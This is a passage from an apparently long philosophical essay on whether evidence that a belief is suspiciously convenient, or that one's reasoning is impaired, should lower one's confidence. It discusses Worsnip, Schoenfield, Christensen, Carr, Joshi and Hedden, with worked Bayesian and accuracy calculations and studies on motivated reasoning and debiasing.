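Worsnip argues that Tal's dilemma depends on two meanings of "superfluous". In the first sense, evidence is superfluous if it serves no useful purpose for the person who has it. People can ignore such evidence, but a correct warning of bias isn't superfluous in this sense, because it can alert someone to a mistake he hasn't noticed. In the second sense, evidence is superfluous if it supports the same attitude as the evidence the person already had. A correct warning is superfluous in this sense, but it would be safe to ignore only if the person were certain that he already had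 the right attitude. Connor, unlike a flawless reasoner, can't be certain of that.

The problem with Tal's reasoning is that it implies an author should ignore all of a proofreader's corrections, since each one either changes a word that was right or points out a word the author should already have spelled differently. The two possibilities are also not equally likely. As Worsnip notes, good evidence that someone is irrational is usually correct, because otherwise it would not be good evidence.

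Tal accepts that people who want their beliefs to fit their evidence would do well to heed such warnings. But he calls this prudence and says rationality doesn't require it, just as it doesn't require a good night's sleep, which also improves our thinking. He recognizes that sleeping, unlike revising a belief, is an action, so he adds a second example. Psychologists tell Watson that he is terrible at assessing evidence but has decent instincts, and that he is slightly more likely to reach the belief his evidence supports if he follows his hunch. Tal thinks it would still be irrational for Watson to believe something because of a hunch.

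But once Watson knows how his hunches have turned out, they become a kind of evidence. A detective who trusts a trained dog to find drugs is relying on evidence, even though he can't smell what the dog smells. If Watson's hunches tend to match what the evidence supports, and the evidence tends to point to the truth, a hunch is a weak sign of the truth. Likewise, Connor's feeling that his arguments are strong is evidence only to the extent that such feelings are reliable in people like him. Learning how reliable they are is more like learning the dog's record than like getting a good night's sleep.

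Tal could insist that "rational" refers only to what the original evidence supports, even if a person is badly placed to discover it. Connor would then have to decide how confident to be without knowing what was rational for him, and Tal would advise him that it is prudent to take the warning into account.

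## Perfect reasoners and real ones

Philosophers often study rationality by asking what a perfectly rational thinker would believe. They usually describe her as a Bayesian, who starts with a credence in every claim and changes her credences only by conditionalization, which sets each new credence equal to her old credence conditional on what she has learned. If she would ignore signs of her own bias, Connor seems to have a reason to ignore the convenience of his belief.

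### A warning from ground control

Schoenfield's *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* (2025) describes a case much like Aisha's. A cargo pilot is 50% confident that she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. She knows that her gauge readings strongly support one answer or the other, and she correctly works out that she has enough. Then ground control tells her, wrongly but credibly, that she has had hypoxia, which would make her reasoning no better than chance. Many philosophers think her credence should go back to about 50%.

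Conditionalization gives a different result, because it depends on what the pilot would have thought before takeoff. Suppose she would have been 99% confident of having enough fuel, given those readings. Hypoxia doesn't change how much fuel she has, so she would also have been 99% confident given those readings *and* hypoxia. Once she learns both, conditionalization leaves her 99% confident.

Suppose that on 1,000 flights the gauges show exactly these readings, and 990 of the planes have enough fuel. If the pilot is hypoxic on 100 of those flights, we should expect about 99 of those 100 planes to have enough. Now suppose that on 1,000 flights a hypoxic pilot *concludes* that there is enough fuel, whatever the gauges show. Only about 500 of those planes have enough. The flight of Schoenfield's pilot belongs to both groups. A perfect Bayesian would go by the readings, because she never loses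 track of what they mean. The pilot seems unable to do that, so she should go by how often conclusions like hers are right.

Connor's case has the same structure. If he had known from the start how strongly every possible argument supports the claim that income tax is theft, his later fortune would have no bearing on the claim.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that models of ideal rationality leave out reasoning. An ideally rational thinker already knows whatever follows from what she knows, so she never needs to work anything out. A warning that someone has reasoned badly is therefore about something these models don't cover.

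Schoenfield lists several odd results that follow if the pilot does go back to 0.5. Before takeoff, the pilot would have expected to be more accurate if she ignored any such warning. She would also have expected the credence that fits only the gauge readings to be more accurate than the one that fits all her evidence. And she could have foreseen that the warning would mislead her, because she would have preferred the credence that was rational without it to the one that was rational with it.

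Bayesians don't have this problem with the wall under the red light. Someone who learns about the light should return to the credence she had before she looked. She would have agreed to this in advance, because she already knew that a wall's appearance under such a light is little evidence of its color.

Brian Hedden and Kevin Dorst argued in 2022 that almost all evidence is partly higher-order evidence. For example, someone who thinks a drug probably works will expect a new study to support it, so the study's existence is some evidence about what it supports. If Bayesian norms fail for all higher-order evidence, they fail almost everywhere. In a conference talk, Elmitt (2026) argued that this conclusion rests on confusing two kinds of higher-order evidence, and that we can accept Hedden and Dorst's observation without concluding that Bayesian norms fail so widely.

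### Reasoning as an instrument

The pilot could treat her own reasoning as a gauge that may be faulty, as we treated Connor's judgment when we estimated how far his confidence should fall. Schoenfield thinks this can't rescue the usual explanation of the case, which is that the warning makes the pilot unsure what her readings support and therefore unsure that she has enough fuel.

Suppose her reasoning is an instrument for detecting which answer the readings support. It indicates "enough fuel", so she becomes confident that the readings support that answer. When she learns that the instrument is no better than chance, she should go back to whatever she thought before she used it. To end up at 50%, she must have started out 50% confident that the readings support "enough fuel" and 50% confident that they support the opposite. But if she thinks the readings are equally likely to justify a credence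 of 0.99 and a credence of 0.01, her credence given the readings should be

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5

So the readings alone make it rational to be 50% confident. That contradicts the description of the case, in which the readings strongly support one answer.

Schoenfield considers a repair on which the readings alone support neither answer, and only the readings together with the pilot's judgment support "enough fuel". But the pilot's judgment was that the readings alone support "enough fuel". If she accepts the repair, she knows that they don't, and she can hardly go on judging that they do. Schoenfield traces the problem to the word "rational", which is used here both for what the instrument is meant to detect and for how the pilot should use the instrument.

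She suggests distinguishing two kinds of credence instead. A person's instantaneous credence is what she would say within a few seconds, and her reflective credence is what she would say after unlimited careful thought. Before the flight, the pilot has an instantaneous credence of 0.5 that she would have enough fuel given these readings, but her reflective credence is high. The pilot treats her reflective self as an expert whose opinion she hasn't heard yet. She adopts that opinion after thinking the problem through, but when she hears about the hypoxia, she stops trusting the expert and goes back to 0.5. Her instantaneous credences follow conditionalization throughout, and she never has to wonder what rationality requires.

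The pilot's reflective credences don't follow the rule, and Schoenfield explains why with an analogy. Your "paper credence" is the opinion you would have after reading every piece of paper within arm's reach. If a newspaper on your table predicts rain, you have a high paper credence in rain, even if you haven't read it. When somebody moves the newspaper across the room, your paper credence changes, though you have learned nothing about the weather. Similarly, hypoxia puts the results of clear thinking out of the pilot's reach.

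Schoenfield presents this as a sketch of what she is doing when she gives up a belief after such a warning, not as a theory of ideal thinkers. It fits Connor well. His starting credence about tax can be the one he would give before thinking it over, and his reliability is how much he should trust the conclusions he reaches by thinking. Used this way, the instrument formula treats his judgment as evidence of the truth about tax, so Schoenfield's contradiction doesn't arise. But it then describes someone who has to think to find out what his arguments support, which a perfect Bayesian never has to do.

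### Following a plan and attempting one

Bayesians have an argument for conditionalization based on accuracy. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if the claim is false. One common measure of inaccuracy is the squared error, which for a credence of 0.9 is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.9² = 0.81 if it is false. In 2006 Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that, under certain conditions, a person who wants to be accurate should expect to do best by conditionalizing.

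Suppose a question has two possible answers that are equally likely at the outset, and the answer that the evidence supports is right 90% of the time. A person who reads the evidence correctly and puts a credence of 0.9 in the answer it supports will have an average error of

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09

If the person reads the evidence no better than chance, the answer he prefers will be right only half the time. A credence of 0.9 in that answer then gives an average error of

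0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41

A credence of 0.5 has an error of 0.25 whichever answer is right.

Someone who has just received a warning like the pilot's could adopt a rule of putting 0.9 confidence in whichever answer the evidence supports, or a rule of staying at 0.5. A person who *followed* the 0.9 rule would have an average error of 0.09 even if the warning was correct, because following the rule means picking the answer that the evidence in fact supports. A person who *attempted* to follow it while impaired would have an average error of 0.41. Anybody can stay at 0.5, so that rule gives an average error of 0.25 whether it is followed or only attempted, which makes the 0.9 rule better to follow but worse to attempt while impaired.

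Schoenfield's *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (2018) makes this distinction precise. The standard approach scores a rule by how accurate people would be if they conformed to it, and Schoenfield shows that on this approach Aisha should ignore the warning about hypoxia. This holds even if Aisha learns something about her present state, such as "I am impaired now", a case Greaves and Wallace's original result did not cover. If we instead score a rule by how accurate people would be if they planned to follow it, lowering one's confidence scores better. Similarly, a tennis player who can't place the ball exactly does better to aim a little inside the line, although aiming at the line would be best if her aim were perfect.

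Connor can choose from more than two credences. This table assumes, as before, that an unbiased judgment is right 90% of the time and a biased one 50% of the time. The last column gives the average error if Connor lowers his credence to match his overall reliability.

| Chance that Connor is biased | Average error if he keeps 0.9 | Average error if he drops to 0.5 | Average error if he matches his reliability |
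|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.090 (credence 0.90) |
| 17% | 0.144 | 0.250 | 0.140 (credence 0.83) |
| 55% | 0.266 | 0.250 | 0.218 (credence 0.68) |
| 100% | 0.410 | 0.250 | 0.250 (credence 0.50) |

Matching Connor's reliability is never worse than the alternatives. When the chance of bias is only 17%, though, he does almost as well by ignoring it and would do much worse by giving up his opinion altogether. When the chance is 55%, he would do slightly better to have no opinion than to stay at 0.9.

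Schoenfield thinks the 0.9 rule could still be a requirement of rationality even though impaired people can't expect to follow it. She imagines being bad at predicting matches that she cares about. Half the time she is a bit overconfident because of wishful thinking, and half the time she is a bit underconfident because she fears disappointment. Even if she knows this and can't help it, a credence inflated by wishful thinking is still irrational.

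She also considers the rule "believe all and only the truths". Someone who followed it would make no errors, but she knows of no philosopher who thinks rationality requires it. The usual explanation is that people can't respond to information they don't have. This doesn't explain what is wrong with telling the pilot to stay at 99%, because the pilot has the gauge readings and only has reason to doubt that she has understood them.

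*Best Laid Plans* and other papers in this debate therefore focus on an assumption behind the standard argument, which Schoenfield calls Best-Plan-to-Follow. In her statement of it, quoted in *Best Laid Plans*, the rational plan is the one a rational person would choose in advance if she wanted whoever *followed* it to be as accurate as possible. If she instead wanted accuracy for people who adopt the plan but may carry it out badly, the accuracy argument for ignoring a warning would no longer work.

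### Worsnip's case against ideal theory

Worsnip thinks that many arguments for Anti-Significance depend on what he calls ideal theory. Ideal theorists begin by describing a perfect thinker and say that real people should come as close to her as they can. They also judge a norm only by what would happen if people followed it perfectly, and ignore what happens when people try and fail.

The first commitment seems to support Anti-Significance because a perfect thinker always sees what her arguments support. Any evidence that she has misjudged them is misleading, so she should ignore it, and if we should imitate her, we should ignore such evidence too. Worsnip replies that we know we are not perfect. A driver who needs a second to brake should not follow a truck as closely as a driver with instant reactions safely could. Likewise, what is rational for Connor to believe can differ from what a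 perfectly rational thinker would believe in his place.

The second commitment matters when people try to follow Anti-Significance. The norm allows Connor to keep his belief only if the arguments support it. But he has to judge that for himself, and beliefs that come from motivated reasoning seem well supported to the people who hold them. So nearly everybody who tries to follow the norm will keep their convenient beliefs, including many whose beliefs are badly supported.

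Defenders of Anti-Significance can answer that those people are breaking the norm, so their mistakes don't count against it. Worsnip says this answer assumes the second commitment. He thinks we should not want norms that people can exploit in this way. Connor can insist that his motives are irrelevant and only his arguments count, and a philosopher who defends him can truthfully say that accepting Anti-Significance doesn't mean approving of biased beliefs. According to Worsnip, this deniability is part of what makes the norm useful to people with something to protect. He even suspects that some philosophers accept the norm because it protects their own convenient views, without realizing that this is why.

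Connor's critics may not be able to refute him. If he gives one moral principle slightly too much weight, no calculation can show the mistake. He may also start from a basic moral premise that his critics can't prove false, such as that people have an absolute right to what they earn. Worsnip thinks that if Connor accepted the premise because he liked the conclusions it led to, we should still be suspicious of it even though it is hard to refute.

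Significance can be exploited too. Connor would have to judge how well his belief suits him and how likely he is to be biased, and wishful thinking could influence these judgments as easily as it influenced his view of tax. But other people can check his tax bill and perhaps what he wrote at nineteen, while they can't check how much weight he gives to a moral principle. So the exploitability argument favors Significance, though less decisively than it would if Significance couldn't be abused.

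Worsnip compares his argument with one by the political philosopher Charles Mills. John Rawls had begun with a theory of a perfectly just society because he thought it necessary for dealing with real injustice later. Mills complained that philosophers had never moved on to real injustice. McKenna and Dunne, in *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory in Epistemology*, explain that he accepted abstraction, which every theory needs, but objected to treating the actual world as a mere deviation from the ideal one, and to leaving out matters such as oppression and people's cognitive limits. He also thought that behaving as though the world were ideal could make it worse. Mills called his 2005 paper "'Ideal Theory' as Ideology", and Worsnip thinks that ideal theory in epistemology can serve an ideological purpose in roughly the same way.

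Worsnip's last objection is to how philosophers choose examples. Everyone agrees that Connor should be less confident if his arguments are bad, so defenders of Anti-Significance often say that the interesting cases are those with good arguments. They stipulate that Connor's arguments are good and ask whether he should still lose confidence. Worsnip thinks this distorts readers' intuitions. Readers see only cases in which the warning of bias is misleading, although good evidence of bias is usually right. They may also imagine that Connor knows his arguments are good. If he knew that, he could ignore the warning, but he has strong evidence that his view of the arguments may be biased. Worsnip would rather describe what Connor knows, leave open whether his arguments are good, and then ask what he should believe.

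The philosopher Zoë Johnson King made a similar point in 2022: nobody tells real people whether their hunches are reliable, so verdicts that depend on this information are little help to someone deciding what to think. She was replying to Amia Srinivasan, who in 2020 had defended externalism, roughly the view that whether a belief is justified can depend on facts the believer can't detect. Both want epistemologists to test their theories on politically serious cases, but they reach opposite conclusions. An externalist can say that Connor's belief is unjustified if his wealth has made his judgment unreliable, even if he doesn't suspect it. An internalist, who thinks that justification depends on the believer's own perspective, is better placed to tell him what to do about his doubts.

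### Perfect thinkers who doubt themselves

Worsnip's account leaves out an important requirement, that the perfect thinker must be certain she is perfect before she can safely ignore evidence that she is biased. A perfect reasoner need not know everything, and Christensen (2007) argues in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?* that she probably could not be rationally certain of her own perfection. A spotless record doesn't show that she won't make a mistake tomorrow, and she can't confirm her perfection by introspection, since some impairments feel like clear thinking.

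In an example like the one about the student whose coffee may be drugged, Christensen imagines proving a complicated theorem and then learning that his coffee probably contained a drug that makes 99% of people reason badly without noticing. Even if he belongs to the immune 1% and his proof is flawless, it would be irrational for him to be certain of the theorem. A perfect thinker who received the same misleading evidence should lose some confidence too. If Christensen is right, copying a perfect thinker would not lead to Anti-Significance, and Connor could accept the first commitment of ideal theory and still take his bias seriously.

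This causes a problem for the Bayesian description of perfection. Suppose the thinker has a credence of 0.01 that the theorem is false and that she believes it only because of a mistake. Then she can't be more than 99% confident that it is true. But the laws of probability require complete confidence in every truth of logic. Christensen concludes that a thinker with evidence that she might be fallible can't meet three attractive ideals at once: respecting logic, proportioning her beliefs to her evidence, and matching her confidence in her conclusions to her confidence in the reasoning behind them.

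Christensen does not conclude that we should stop studying ideal thinkers. He suggests, for example, that people may be unable to avoid wishful thinking entirely, or to predict the effects of social policies without any influence from self-interest. But we can judge how badly Connor does at these things without supposing that anybody does them perfectly, just as we can compare the efficiency of cars although no engine is perfectly efficient. Christensen also does not think that epistemologists have to provide guidance for self-improvement, since we call people with severe delusions irrational even when they can do nothing about it.

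But Christensen came to doubt that people always become more rational by getting closer to the ideal. If he ignored the news about the drug and became certain of his theorem, he would have exactly the credence that probability theory requires, but he would be less rational. Christensen thinks idealized models are valuable, so his doubt is a concession to Worsnip.

Some philosophers hope to change the models instead. Carr suggests that a theory based on accuracy can allow thinkers to doubt their own rationality if it stops treating choosing a credence as simply choosing whatever has the best expected consequences.

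### Rules for people who have already broken one

Jennifer Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* also defends ideal epistemology in general, comparing epistemic norms to library rules. Kerry ought to return her books by 6 p.m. But it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, so she ought to return them tomorrow and pay a fine. These instructions don't conflict, because the second takes her lateness as given. Carr thinks "ought" works the same way in epistemology. We hold some human limitations fixed when we say what an ordinary person ought to believe, but none when we say what an ideal thinker ought to believe.

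This allows us to accept part of both views about Connor. Ideally, he ought to give each argument about income tax exactly the weight it deserves, in which case his money would make no difference. But if he can't be sure of doing that, he ought to lower his confidence to allow for bias.

Carr nevertheless thinks only the ideal norms are fundamental. Norms for ordinary people depend on which limitations we decide to hold fixed, and she doubts there is a principled way to choose. We blame people for overrating the moral superiority of their own side in a quarrel but not for having limited memories, although both failings are common. One could even call Connor's belief "rational given his greed", but this would be faint praise. Significance treats his bias both as a fact he has to plan around and as a fault.

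She also argues that the norms for ordinary people are partly conventions. One person might want to see 23 quokkas with black noses before being 80% confident that all quokkas have them, while another might want to see only 19. Neither standard is obviously more likely to lead to the truth. But people can learn from each other more easily if they share a standard, so communities have a reason to settle on one.

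In *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*, Nick Hughes rejects conventionalism of this kind. He holds that it is rational to have a belief about a question only if one can form it in a way that reliably gets the answer right, and that otherwise one should suspend judgment. He imagines a mathematical theorem that is far too hard for him to prove. A community of mathematical geniuses might find it easy, but whatever their conventions, they would be wrong to call him irrational for having no opinion about it. By contrast, if someone's brain makes him favor evidence for what he already believes, and this makes his beliefs unreliable, Hughes thinks those beliefs are irrational even if he can't do anything about it.

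Hughes also considers a person who has overwhelming evidence that a friend has committed murder but doesn't believe it because he doesn't want to. It would be absurd to call this person rational on the grounds that he can't both face the evidence and believe what he likes. So on Hughes's theory, people can be excused from having an opinion because their abilities are limited, but not because they don't want to have it.

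Hughes's theory is designed for imperfect people, yet it does not automatically support Significance. On his theory, whether Connor's belief is rational depends on whether his way of forming beliefs is reliable, not on whether he has evidence that it isn't. If Connor is a billionaire whose money has never affected his judgment, his belief might be rational even though it looks suspicious. To show that convenience matters, we therefore need not only to give up the assumption of perfect thinkers but also to accept Worsnip's claim that a norm should take account of what people can tell about themselves.

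### True norms and useful advice

A defender of Anti-Significance can accept that people follow it badly and still say that it is true, though its bad effects may be a reason not to recommend it. Worsnip credits this suggestion to Roger White and notes that Brian Weatherson has proposed sharply separating what it is rational for people to believe from what we should advise them to believe. Similarly, some utilitarians think that we should do whatever produces the most happiness, but that people would calculate this so badly that we should teach them ordinary moral rules instead.

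Worsnip finds this an awkward position for a philosopher to defend in print, because publishing the view is a way of recommending it. Philosophers could try to keep it among themselves, but he dislikes that picture of philosophy, and philosophers are as prone to motivated reasoning as anyone else. These points make the position uncomfortable to hold, but they don't show that it is false. Similarly, a doctor may have good reasons not to publish a fact that patients would misuse, even though it is true.

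More fundamentally, he replies that truth and usefulness are not entirely separate here. He holds that an epistemic norm is true partly because it serves the purposes we should want such norms to serve. One such purpose is to let people criticize arguments that are smokescreens for someone's interests. Significance allows this criticism, which Anti-Significance prevents, and he counts that in favor of Significance being true.

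Worsnip recognizes that this is the most disputable part of his case. If a health agency exaggerated a drug's danger so that fewer people would take it, the exaggeration might be useful, but its usefulness wouldn't make it more accurate. Worsnip can answer that norms are not predictions, and that there may be nothing to make a norm true apart from the purposes it serves. But then we need to know which purposes count. People also want norms that protect an unpopular thinker from having her arguments dismissed, and this purpose might favor Anti-Significance. Critics also may not need Significance. An externalist could call Connor's belief unjustified because his judgment about tax is unreliable, and could cite his wealth as evidence of this, without claiming that his wealth changes what he ought to believe.

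Some epistemologists would object even earlier. According to McKenna and Dunne, Mona Simion argues that epistemologists should study how people ought to form beliefs and leave how they actually do to psychologists and sociologists. She allows that this research can limit what people ought to do, since nobody ought to do what is impossible. That gives Worsnip a partial reply, because Connor can't reliably tell good reasoning about tax from reasoning that his wishes have influenced. Neil Levy, whose work on convenient beliefs bears on Bernie's case, complains that philosophers have given abstract theories too much attention, partly because those theories carry more prestige.

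Worsnip also has an argument that doesn't depend on the purposes of norms. If people who try to keep only their well-supported beliefs will fail badly, then perhaps they ought to adopt a policy of lowering their confidence whenever a belief is suspiciously convenient. And if they ought to do that, he says, Significance is true, at least in the sense of "ought" that should guide what people believe. The accuracy example supports him. If the chance of bias is 55%, billionaires like Connor who judged their own arguments and kept a credence of 0.9 would have an average error of 0.266, compared with 0.218 if they lowered it to 0.68.

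Someone could still object that a good policy for managing one's mind is different from a correct response to evidence. A man who always loses his temper at family dinners might be wise to stay at home, even though it would be best to go and keep calm. The same distinction applies to Connor, but it doesn't justify keeping his credence at 0.9. If he kept it there, he would be like the man who goes to dinner because the best guest would go, and then loses his temper.

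## How far the doubt spreads, and how a convenient belief can be checked

If Connor ought to be less sure about income tax, it is hard to see whose political beliefs escape the same doubt. A nurse who wants more public spending may get a raise from it, and a pensioner who opposes inflation is protecting her savings. People with no money at stake still gain from agreeing with their friends and from thinking that their side is just. An argument that casts doubt on nearly every political belief seems to prove too much.

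As with the billionaires who might crave admiration as much as money, an opinion is no sign of bias unless it suits its holder better than the alternatives would have. But even people whose opinions don't suit them better than the alternatives have to allow for how common motivated reasoning is in general, which accounted for most of Connor's lost confidence in the billionaires example. How much doubt applies to everyone therefore depends on that base rate, which psychologists dispute.

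### Three skeptical problems

In *Skepticism Motivated* (2020), Carter and McKenna describe three ways motivated reasoning might threaten people's beliefs, each affecting more beliefs than the last. They start with two impressionable students who trust whatever the people around them approve of. One grows up in a household that dismisses climate science and concludes that the planet isn't warming. Hardly anyone would call his belief justified, so the first problem is easy to accept.

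The other student, Tim, grows up in a household that respects climate science. He correctly believes that humans are warming the planet, and he knows good evidence for it. Carter and McKenna argue that his belief is still unjustified, because he accepts the evidence only because his community approves of it. They compare him with Rae, who trusts only French mapmakers. She ignores three pieces of evidence when an Italian presents them but accepts them when a Frenchman does. Her belief rests on good reasons, but she relies on them because a Frenchman presented them, not because they are good.

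Carter and McKenna accept that deferring to recognized authorities is a sensible way to form beliefs, provided that those authorities are likely to know. But they think that people often defer to those who share their values instead, and that this works badly. In a survey by Kahan and two colleagues, 78% of people on the left but only 19% on the right thought that most scientists agree that temperatures are rising. Only 20% on the left and 37% on the right thought that most scientists agree that nuclear waste can be safely buried. The US National Academy of Sciences had reported a consensus for both claims, so the right was further from it on temperatures and the left was further from it on nuclear waste.

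The third problem concerns Diane, who has the same upbringing as Tim but accepts the evidence because it strikes her as good. She then reads the psychology of motivated reasoning and realizes that she can't rule out having reasoned as Tim did. On some theories, she then loses her justification for the belief, or at least her knowledge. Michael Bergmann's theory, for example, holds roughly that a belief is defeated whenever the believer thinks it is.

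It is hard to accept that Diane would have been better off not reading the research. This is less strange if confidence comes in degrees, because she then loses only as much as the chance of bias warrants. Carter and McKenna don't insist on the second or third conclusion. They concede that real people's beliefs have more complicated causes than those of their imagined students.

The philosopher Maarten van Doorn replies in *The Skeptical Import of Motivated Reasoning* that the psychological evidence is too weak to support these conclusions. It can be rational to look harder for flaws in a study that conflicts with one's other beliefs, as Ann and Ben's disagreement about the death penalty illustrated.

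Diane's case also depends on the claim that sophisticated people are at least as prone to motivated reasoning as others, and perhaps more so. Part of the evidence was Kahan's finding that numerate people disagree most along political lines, but later studies failed to reproduce it. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* examines the proposed mechanism and argues that the effect involves no motivated reasoning, even on Kahan's own definition.

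Van Doorn's reply lowers the base rate but doesn't bring it to zero, because it doesn't apply to experiments that assign people a wish at random. If bias affects 10% of people instead of 40%, and a biased judgment is no better than a coin toss, a person who would otherwise be 90% confident should be 86% confident. Nearly everyone has some reason to doubt, but for most people the doubt is small and falls far short of skepticism.

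### Partisans who agree with their side about everything

Joshi's *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (2020) considers a group with more reason for doubt, Americans who hold all the usual opinions of one political side. He lists nine claims, about abortion, carbon taxes, immigration, same-sex marriage, the minimum wage, gun control, affirmative action, policing and business regulation. A view on one doesn't seem to commit anyone to a view on another. Yet in a survey of 406 people, each answer correlated with how liberal or conservative the person was, at between about 0.48 and 0.58. A single left–right scale accounted for 44% of the variation in the answers.

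If a partisan is right about all nine questions, people on the other side are wrong about all nine. Someone answering by coin toss would get all nine wrong only about once in 512 attempts. Ignorance would make the other side's answers random, so the partisan has to explain why they choose the wrong answer every time. A single mistake can explain this when questions are connected. For example, an engineer with the wrong figure for the moon's gravity will get a whole series of calculations wrong. It is harder to think of a mistake that would mislead people about both guns and the minimum wage.

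Joshi thinks the most promising explanation comes from moral psychology. Jonathan Haidt argues that conservatives respond strongly to considerations of loyalty, authority and sanctity, while liberals care mainly about harm and fairness. A liberal could claim that the first three distort moral judgment, but a conservative could claim that liberals fail to see their moral importance. Each would have to show that their own claim was right, and Joshi concludes that otherwise both should moderate their views.

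This argument does not apply to people whose opinions follow from one principle, and Joshi gives libertarians and Marxists as examples. It may therefore not apply to Connor either, if he opposes income tax for the same reason that he opposes drug laws and border controls. Joshi's argument is about a partisan whose unrelated opinions match one another, but Connor's belief is suspicious because it matches his finances.

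In *The Rational Partisan*, Hedden objects that we should expect to find the truth where opinions cluster. Suppose 100,000 people think independently about Joshi's nine questions, and each has a 60% chance of getting any given question right. About 1,000 people will get all nine right, about 670 will give any particular set of answers with one mistake, and about 26 will get all nine wrong. The completely correct set is the most common one, even though few people hold it.

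Other clusters could form around opinion leaders whose followers copy all their answers. If there are two clusters and there is no evidence of which one formed by copying, a member of either has about a 50% chance of being right about everything, up from 1%. But her confidence on each question that divides the clusters should fall from 60% to about 50%. So Hedden denies that clustering is suspicious in itself, but he agrees with Joshi that partisans without a tie-breaker should be less sure of their disputed opinions.

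Hedden suggests that the arguments themselves could break the tie, and so could a person's memory of having thought independently. Such a memory is not much help against motivated reasoning, because people who were led by a wish also remember thinking for themselves. Relying on the arguments raises again the question of how well a partisan can judge them.

### Turning the doubt on its advocates

People who use the argument from convenience usually apply it to other people's beliefs. In *Why Do Intellectuals Oppose Capitalism?*, the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick applied it to professors and writers. He argued that schools give their highest rewards to children who are good with words, and that these children grow up expecting society to do the same. In his view, they come to resent markets because markets reward other things. Egalitarian professors may also benefit more directly from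 their views if their universities depend on public money.

Nozick's theory gives a reason why intellectuals would want capitalism to be unjust, but professors may also have read more about its failures. The theory was convenient for Nozick too, since he defended markets and could see his critics as people disappointed that the market didn't reward them as school had. In his favor, he was very good with words himself, so his theory would predict that he opposed capitalism.

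G. A. Cohen put the title question of his book *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000) to people who shared his politics. Many well-paid professors believe that incomes should be far more equal, but also that achieving this is the government's job, so they need not give away their own salaries in the meantime. They have more reason to check the second belief, which protects their income for now, than the first, which may cost them money if they win the argument.

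Researchers who study bias have interests too. Josh May, in *Confessions of a Motivated Reasoner*, writes that scientists deceive themselves about their choices more often than they commit fraud, and that they usually do so for status rather than money. Psychologists can advance their careers by showing that people are irrational, as can critics who show that those psychologists were wrong.

Philosophers who think that the causes of a belief don't matter may be protecting their own faith, as Jennifer may be. But Worsnip's opposite view may also suit its defenders. Three of his four examples, the billionaire, the conservative justice and Jennifer, the religious philosopher, hold views that are probably unpopular among academic philosophers. He wants a theory that allows criticism of smokescreens, and people who want that tend to have particular smokescreens in mind. Bernie is a socialist and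 Jennifer belongs to Worsnip's own profession, so including them is some evidence that he applies the argument evenly.

One might think that the argument refutes itself if its advocates have to doubt it. Suppose an advocate is 80% confident in Significance, and noticing that it suits her would cost her 10 points if she were sure that convenience matters. She isn't sure, so a rough way to allow for that is to take the reduction in proportion to her final confidence, *c*:

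*c* = 0.8 − 0.1*c*

This gives a confidence of about 0.73. She becomes somewhat less sure of the principle but keeps applying it to herself and to Connor.

### Do the doubts cancel out?

When each side shows that the other is biased, whether they can treat the two biases as cancelling out and go back to the arguments depends on what people had concluded beforehand. Suppose Connor thinks that he is right 90% of the time about tax, and that his opponent, a union official, is right only 70% of the time because of her job. By the earlier calculation for disagreements, he should be about 79% sure that he is right. If he then learns that his wealth has reduced his own reliability to 70%, he should be only 50% sure.

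The two biases cancel only in that neither person now has a better claim than the other. Connor doesn't get his 79% back, because it depended on treating only his opponent as biased. People who had suspected only their opponents therefore lose the most confidence when suspicion is mutual, while someone who had already treated his opponent as an equal loses none.

Both of them can still improve their position by looking for better evidence. Joshi recommends that a partisan look for the evidence the other side relies on. He doesn't think she should switch a few opinions at random, because that would make her less partisan without making her more rational. Following this advice is harder if the other side won't do the same. Joshi's *Zetetic Intransigence and Democratic Participation* (2025) argues that there are fair ways to adjust our beliefs when others disagree, but no fully satisfying way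 to deal with fellow citizens who refuse to moderate how they gather evidence.

### Checking a convenient belief

A check can separate sound convenient beliefs from unsound ones only if the sound ones pass it more often. Introspection does badly by this standard. If 95% of unbiased people and 90% of biased people feel that they have been fair, the feeling should raise Connor's confidence that he is unbiased from 45% to only 46%.

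Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named the problem the "bias blind spot" in 2002. When asked about eight biases, including letting self-interest affect one's judgments about the greater good, people rated themselves as less prone than the average American. In a further study, most of those who had rated themselves better than their peers stood by their ratings even after reading that people tend to overrate themselves. In 2015 Irene Scopelliti and colleagues reported that only one of 661 adults said they were more biased than the average person.

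Doctors show the same pattern where money is involved. In a 2001 survey by Michael Steinman and colleagues, 61% of trainee doctors said drug companies' promotions didn't influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought other doctors were equally unaffected. Pronin and Matthew Kugler found in 2007 that people stopped claiming to be less biased than their peers after learning how little introspection reveals. Learning this could make Connor more modest, but it wouldn't help him work out which of his beliefs to doubt.

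Trying to be fair doesn't seem to help much either. Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) repeated the death penalty experiment in which students had favored the study they agreed with. They told some students to be as objective as possible, like a judge or a juror, and these students were as biased as those who got no such advice. They told others to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Those students did not favor their own side. Most of the students probably thought they were already being objective, whereas the second instruction gave them something specific to do.

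Babcock, Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff reported something similar in 1997, using the lawsuit over the motorcycle collision. When they asked participants to list weaknesses in their own case, the gap between the two sides' predictions of the judge's award fell from about $22,000 to under $5,000, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. By contrast, telling people about the bias didn't make their own predictions less biased, and having them write an essay for the opposing side seemed, if anything, to make things slightly worse.

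Connor could use both successful methods. He could list the weakest points in his case and ask whether he would accept his theory of property if it implied that his fortune belonged to his employees. But someone with years of practice may list only weaknesses he knows how to answer. A critic who thinks income tax is just would produce a better list.

Another approach is to pay people for accuracy. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues asked Americans factual questions that Democrats and Republicans usually answer differently. In the first of two experiments, each correct answer improved some participants' chances of winning a gift card in a raffle. According to the results quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (Bet On It), incentives reduced the gap between the parties by about 55% in one experiment and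 60% in the other. When participants could also earn a smaller sum for admitting that they didn't know, the gap was about 80% smaller than without payment.

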